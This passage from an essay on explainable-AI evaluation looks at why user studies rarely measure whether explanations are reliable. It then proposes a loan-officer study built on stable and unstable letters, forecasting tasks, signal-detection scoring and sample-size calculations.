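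Interactive systems do not necessarily allow this either. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found interactive elements in 18 of the healthcare papers, but their count included features such as filters and pop-up notes, which change the display but not the patient's data.

### No standard question

Many researchers complain that the field lacks standard ways to evaluate explanations with users. Kim, Maathuis and Sent found that only 19 of the 73 papers they reviewed used a questionnaire or other framework that another paper in the sample also used. The rest used new measures or ones adapted from a study that appeared only once.

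Even researchers who chose the same questionnaire often changed it. Four studies used the explanation satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues, which had nine items at the time. Two used eight items with a 5-point scale, one used five items with a 7-point scale, and the fourth gave no details. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues likewise found that, in healthcare, most researchers wrote their own questions and almost none reused a question from an earlier study.

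The reviewers describe this as an obstacle to comparing studies. The inference that it also discourages researchers from measuring reliability is not very strong, because researchers regularly write new questions about trust, which has no standard question either.

The lack of a standard may have a weaker effect, making reliability easier to overlook. Researchers planning a study can adapt many published questions about trust, but few about whether explanations agree. They also have many properties to choose from. At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues describe, Timo Speith presented a preliminary review of 160 publications that proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI.

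No study can measure more than a few of these properties. In healthcare, purely quantitative studies measured about four on average, qualitative studies about five, and studies that combined both approaches almost seven. That is roughly 430 measurements across the 82 studies, or an average of about 12 studies for each of the three dozen or so properties in the review. Three studies measured the similarity of explanations. The limit on how many properties a study can measure explains why any one property is uncommon, but not why similarity is so far below average.

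### Few experts

Small samples are another common complaint. Kim, Maathuis and Sent separated studies with professionals who would use the system, such as doctors or teachers, from two kinds of study with lay people.

| Participants | Studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Expert users | 26 | 24 |
| Lay people who would use the system | 18 | 141 |
| Lay people who would not use the system | 33 | 165 |

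Professionals are hard to recruit and have little time. In healthcare, 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider such samples too small to support meaningful conclusions. Only six of the 21 papers acknowledged the problem.

Experts are also the people most likely to know whether a change of reason is justified. A cardiologist may know that a slightly higher blood pressure should alter the explanation for one patient but not for another. Researchers can't easily replace that knowledge with a large online sample. The conflict between sample size and expertise is less severe for trust, which researchers can measure by asking anyone who has used the system.

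Small samples make it difficult to compare a group that sees stable explanations with one that sees unstable explanations, which may explain why good experiments on reliability are rare. But small samples make comparisons of trust difficult too, and researchers measured trust anyway, so sample size does not explain why they so seldom ask even one question about reliability.

A small sample can even be a reason to ask participants about reliability. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend thorough qualitative studies when few participants are available. Ten loan officers are too few for a precise average, but they can read both applicants' letters and say whether the reasons should have matched. Reliability can come up in this kind of study, as it did in the wandering study's interviews.

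### Reliability hidden inside trust

A last possible reason is that researchers believe measuring trust covers reliability. Kim, Maathuis and Sent found that some papers used the system's predictability as a measure of trust. They needed six separate properties to cover everything that researchers had called trust. Stumpf and colleagues warn that Hoffman and colleagues' frequently used trust questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust.

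The reviewers state that trust measures include other concepts, but it is an inference that this leads researchers to neglect reliability. This reason fits the counts better than most of the others because it can explain why the same studies measure trust so often and reliability so rarely. A researcher who has already asked whether a system is predictable may think that asking about consistent explanations would be repetitive.

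A system can make predictable decisions but give erratic reasons for them, so measuring its predictability would not measure the reliability of its explanations. The seminar participants suspected that lay people might not distinguish between a system and its individual explanations. If so, asking about the explanations separately would add little. But the study participants who judged mushrooms and loans did notice when the explanations changed.

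Other measures of trust provide even less information about explanations. Rong and colleagues describe studies that used a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation", and warn that one question cannot capture the different parts of trust. Other studies recorded how often participants agreed with the system. An officer who distrusts the changing reasons in the letters may still agree with every refusal, and would then count as trusting the system completely.

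Researchers could learn a little more from trust questionnaires by publishing the answers to each question separately. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues noticed that some healthcare researchers already do this with standard questionnaires instead of reporting a combined score. Separate answers would show whether participants found the bank's system predictable, even if they trusted it for other reasons. They still wouldn't show what participants thought of the letters, because nobody asked about the letters.

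## How a user study can test reliability

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, define reliability as whether users can expect consistent explanations across repeated or slightly varied cases. This definition covers both repeatability and stability. They argue that users may not act on explanations they see as unreliable, even if those explanations are clear and useful.

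Yet every reliability measure they suggest is a calculation. These include sensitivity scores, mathematical guarantees and "stability certificates", which show how much a model's prediction changes when somebody removes or alters the features in an explanation. A certificate wouldn't show whether two similar loan applicants get the same reason, and none of these measures can show what a loan officer would notice.

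The bank could find out with a study in which researchers first calculate stability and then test people on letters whose faults the researchers already know. Researchers have tried many parts of the design below separately, but the full design is a proposal.

### Choosing the letters

The researchers need a model whose reasons they know, because otherwise they can't tell whether a letter changed because it is faulty or because the model's reasons changed. They could use the simple model described earlier, which relies mainly on debt for incomes below 40,500 and mainly on job history for incomes above that. Schuff and colleagues similarly used a word-scoring system for restaurant reviews.

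The researchers then generate explanations for 1,000 fictional applications. At 10 seconds each, this takes less than three hours. The applications form 499,500 pairs, so if 1% of them are similar, the researchers have about 5,000 similar pairs to choose from. They should run the explanation method twice on each application. If the main reason changes between runs, the method is not repeatable for that application, and the researchers should set it aside.

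The researchers score the remaining pairs by whether their top features match, because each letter gives only one main reason. They should also record a distance-based score, so they can check later which score better predicts what participants notice.

A separate group of loan officers then rates how similar the two applications in each pair look. A distance formula can't replace these judges, since people may group applicants differently than the formula does. The judges shouldn't see the letters, because letters that give different reasons could make the applications seem less alike. They also shouldn't take part in the main study, because the rating task would teach them to look for similar pairs.

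From the pairs that the judges consider very similar, the researchers select four kinds:

| | Letters give the same main reason | Letters give different main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relied on the same factor for both applicants** | Stable: both letters are right | Unstable: one letter is wrong |
| **Model relied on different factors** | Falsely steady: one letter is wrong | Rightly different: both letters are right |

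With this model, the original two applicants are a rightly different pair if both their letters are correct. Unstable pairs can occur just below the cut-off, where a method that averages over neighbouring applications may switch the reason to job history too early. The study needs all four kinds of pair. Without rightly different pairs, participants would always be correct to object when the reason changes. They would also always be correct to approve matching letters if there were no falsely steady pairs.

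### Side by side or spread out

The researchers randomly assign participants to one of two displays. One group sees the two letters of a pair side by side. The other sees one letter at a time, with about seven other letters between the two in a pair. If only the side-by-side group notices faults, the likely obstacle is having to compare letters from memory. If neither group does, showing the letters side by side isn't enough to make people notice the faults.

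*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives some reason to expect a difference. Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped 32 students predict a model's decisions. In one test, students studied 16 examples, then predicted new cases without looking back, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. In the other, the original case and its explanation stayed on the screen while students predicted the decision on an altered version. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points in the second test but not in the first. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people see them next to the inputs.

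### Advice and ratings

The first part of the session measures decisions and perceived reliability before participants are asked to look for wrong letters. Participants read three batches of 16 letters, each supposedly from a different letter-writing system. The order of the batches varies between participants so tiredness or practice doesn't favour one system.

After reading each letter, the participant advises the applicant either to pay off 3,000 of debt or to wait six months before applying again, or refers the case to a colleague. The researchers choose applicants for whom only one of the two changes would lead to approval, which they can check by running the model. In every batch, the model relied on the same factor for both applicants in six pairs and on different factors in two pairs. Debt is the true main reason for ten applicants and job history for six.

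| Batch | Letters | Wrong letters | Correct advice if the participant follows every letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always give the true main reason | 0 | 16 of 16 |
| Switching | Give different reasons within each of the six pairs that should match | 6 | 10 of 16 |
| Always debt | Give debt as the main reason to everybody | 6 | 10 of 16 |

Unstable letters are also less accurate, so participants who prefer the steady batch to the switching batch might be reacting to the wrong letters rather than to the changing reasons. The always-debt batch controls for this because it contains as many wrong letters as the switching batch. A difference between those two batches is therefore better evidence that participants are reacting to instability itself.

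The advice participants give shows whether instability affects what they do. Participants who distrust the switching letters may refer more of those cases to a colleague, even if they never complain about them. The researchers should also compare how often participants follow right and wrong letters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports a similar comparison for correct and incorrect AI advice, but only for cases where people had first decided differently themselves.

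Recording a first decision makes it easier to tell whether people followed the advice or already agreed with it. But as *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) points out, it also forces people to make a choice they might not otherwise have made. The loan study leaves out this step to keep the task closer to ordinary work, so it can't distinguish people who followed a letter from those who already agreed with it.

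After each batch, participants rate statements such as "When two applicants were similar, their letters gave similar main reasons" from 1 to 7, with a separate option for "I did not compare them". This option separates people who noticed no problem from people who never compared the letters. Schuff and colleagues explain that several statements are better than one because researchers can use the correlations between answers to check whether the statements measure the same thing. These ratings measure only impressions. Hase and Bansal found no clear evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were better at predicting the model's output.

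### Forecasting the next explanation

In the second part of the session, participants work through 20 new pairs, five of each kind. For each pair, they read one application and its letter, then the similar application with its letter hidden. They choose the main reason they expect the hidden letter to give: debt, income, savings or time in the job. Then the letter appears.

This adapts an established test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which the input is altered. Chen and colleagues used the second kind to test language models in 2023. In both kinds, people predict the model's decision. In the loan study, participants already know that the bank refused both applicants, and they predict the reason.

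Several precautions that Hase and Bansal took are useful here:

- They measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations. The loan study can't do this, since participants have already read 48 letters, so it needs a comparison group that forecasts the reasons without reading any.
- They balanced the cases so that an altered input had a 50% chance of getting the same decision as the original. In the loan study, somebody who always expects the previous reason again will be right for 10 of the 20 pairs.
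- They required an answer for every case, which stopped people from skipping the difficult ones.

Even with these precautions, explanations had a clear effect in only a few conditions. For tables of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20.

A forecast measures whether people can use one explanation to anticipate the next, which a rating can't show. A participant who has worked out the income cut-off will correctly forecast the reasons for pairs that are stable or rightly different, but will be wrong whenever the second letter is wrong. Such a failed forecast is evidence against the explanation method. Forecasts can't replace the study's other measures, because anybody could perfectly forecast the letters that always cite debt.

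Before recruiting people, researchers can try the task on a computer program. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes algorithmic agents that do the same task as participants, which lets researchers identify promising explanations to test with people. Language models are a riskier substitute because, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns, they can answer without using the explanation. In the loan study, a language model might guess "debt" from general knowledge of lending instead of using the previous letter.

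### Hits and false alarms

Once the second letter is visible, a note shows whether the model relied on the same factor for both applicants, but not which factor. The participant then answers the question "Is one of these two letters wrong?" Participants don't know the true factor, so they can't answer reliably by checking one letter alone. They have to compare the two letters, and those in the spread-out group have to remember the earlier one.

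Ten of the 20 pairs contain a wrong letter. A hit is a "yes" to one of these pairs, and a false alarm is a "yes" to one of the other ten. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this approach, called signal detection, for people who check AI outputs for errors and unfairness. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to tests in which people correct an AI's draft. They warn that counting only hits favors suspicious people, since somebody who objects to everything will find every error. To prevent this, they recommend including true but surprising statements among the errors. Here, pairs whose letters rightly differ serve the same purpose.

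Two numbers summarise a participant's answers:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person distinguishes faulty pairs from sound ones, and is 0 if they can't tell them apart. The criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant the person is to report a fault, and is negative for someone who reports faults readily.

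A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make the result infinite. Peh and colleagues therefore use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of pairs. For example, 8 hits out of 10 become 8.5/11, or 0.77. The table applies this correction to three imaginary loan officers.

| Officer | "Yes" to faulty pairs | "Yes" to sound pairs | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
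|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Carla | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Ana and Ben find the same number of faults, but Ben can hardly tell a faulty pair from a sound one. Carla misses most of the faults because she is reluctant to object, but she tells the pairs apart much better than Ben does. Training that makes people more suspicious could raise Carla's hit rate without improving her judgement. The researchers should also report false alarms separately for stable pairs and for rightly different pairs. If the false alarms are concentrated in the rightly different pairs, people are treating every change of reason as a fault.

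The study deliberately makes faults common. If faults were rare, the same hit and false-alarm rates would make a larger share of the reported faults false. Suppose Ana checks 1,000 similar pairs at a bank where 5% are faulty. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, she reports 40 real faults and 190 false ones. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common faults are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the harms and benefits balance, Ana should report a fault only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely with a fault as without one. In the study, where half of the pairs are faulty, any evidence that favours a fault is enough.

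### How many participants

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found that 194 of 220 papers with user studies gave no reason for their sample size. A common approach is to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of finding it. For two separate groups, the approximate number per group is

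$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A medium difference of 0.5 gives 63 people per group, and the exact calculation for a t-test gives 64. In the restaurant-review study, ratings of predictability had a standard deviation of 0.89, so a medium difference there would have been about 0.45 points on the 7-point scale.

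Comparing two scores from the same person takes far fewer people, because differences in how generously people rate largely cancel out. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives sample sizes for common designs, and the table applies them to the loan study. For scores from the same people, a medium difference is half the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores.

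| Question in the loan study | Total participants, medium difference (0.5) | Total participants, smaller difference (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two display groups differ in sensitivity? | 130 (64 per group, rounded up) | 200 |
| Do the same people rate two batches differently? | 34 | 52 |
| Does the display change the gap between two batches? | 130 | 200 |

Brysbaert recommends planning for an effect size of 0.4, because most effects in psychology are smaller than 0.5. Showing that the display makes no important difference would take about 860 people in two groups, so a statistically non-significant result from 130 people would not be evidence that the display doesn't matter. A small pilot study can test the procedure, but Brysbaert considers it almost worthless for estimating effect size.

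Loan officers are scarce, but each of them can judge more pairs. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, show how this helps:

$$\sigma_s = \sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}}$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the spread of people's average scores, $\sigma_b$ is how much people truly differ, $\sigma_w$ is how much one person's answers vary from trial to trial, and $k$ is the number of trials. Suppose correct forecasts are 20 percentage points more common for stable pairs than for unstable ones, the true gap varies by 20 points between officers, and the gap measured from a single pair of each kind varies by 70 points within one officer.

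| Pairs of each kind per officer | Officers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 106 |
| 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 40 | 13 |

The first few pairs provide most of the benefit, since extra trials can't remove real differences between officers. With five pairs of each kind, the study would need about 30 officers, not many more than the average of 24 in studies with professionals. The bank could therefore test 34 officers with the spread-out display and use about 130 members of the public to compare the displays. Peters and Carman found that 150 of the 220 papers made broad claims about people or users in general, which suggests caution about applying the public's results to officers.

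Extra trials also have a drawback if people's behaviour changes during the session. Baker and colleagues describe a card game in which players chose mostly bad decks for about the first 20 rounds and mostly good ones for the last 40, so the average over all rounds hid both patterns. Loan officers may likewise start comparing letters only after several questions about faults, so the researchers should analyse early and late pairs separately.

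Recruiting more people also can't make up for an unusual choice of letters. Hase and Bansal calculated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the participants and the test cases. The loan study should do the same and give different participants different sets of pairs.

### Which parts are new

| Part of the study | Closest published use | What is new here |
|---|---|---|
| Stability scores for many pairs | Standard in tests without participants | Using the scores to choose letters for a user study |
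| Separate judges of similarity | None of the studies described here | The whole step |
| Side-by-side or spread-out letters | Krishna and colleagues showed two methods' explanations of one prediction together | Comparing displays, with one method and two similar applicants |
| Forecasts | Hase and Bansal, for the model's decisions | Forecasting the explanation |
| Following right and wrong letters | *Beyond AI advice*, for AI advice | Batches with equally many errors but different stability |
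| Hits and false alarms | Langer and colleagues and Peh and colleagues, for errors in AI outputs | Counting justified changes of reason as sound |

The untested parts could fail. The judges might disagree about which applications are similar, or participants might misunderstand the note about the model. A pilot study could reveal either problem.

### Attention and false stability

The side-by-side display draws attention to differences that people might never notice at work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time and lack of motivation among the obstacles to detecting problems in AI systems. The side-by-side group avoids some of these obstacles, so its results show what people can detect under good conditions.

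The spread-out display is more realistic, but it still makes inconsistencies easier to notice than they would be in practice, because every letter has a similar partner. An officer who reads ten random letters may well see no similar pair. Adding unrelated letters would make the session more realistic but longer.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports that participants often didn't read the explanations in detail, and asks how researchers can test understanding without the test itself making people pay more attention. Asking participants for advice and ratings before any question about faults solves only part of this problem, because once they have rated one batch for consistency, they know what to look for in the next. Comparing only the first batch each person read would avoid this, but the comparison would then be between separate groups and need about 64 people per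 batch.

People may also prefer stable explanations that are false. The always-debt and switching batches each contain six wrong letters, so if participants rate the always-debt letters well above the switching ones, they are rewarding steadiness. If they rate the always-debt letters as highly as the steady ones, they haven't noticed the errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, so removing contradictions without correcting the explanation could take away a useful warning. A bank that chose its explanation method only by officers' ratings might tell every applicant that the problem was debt.
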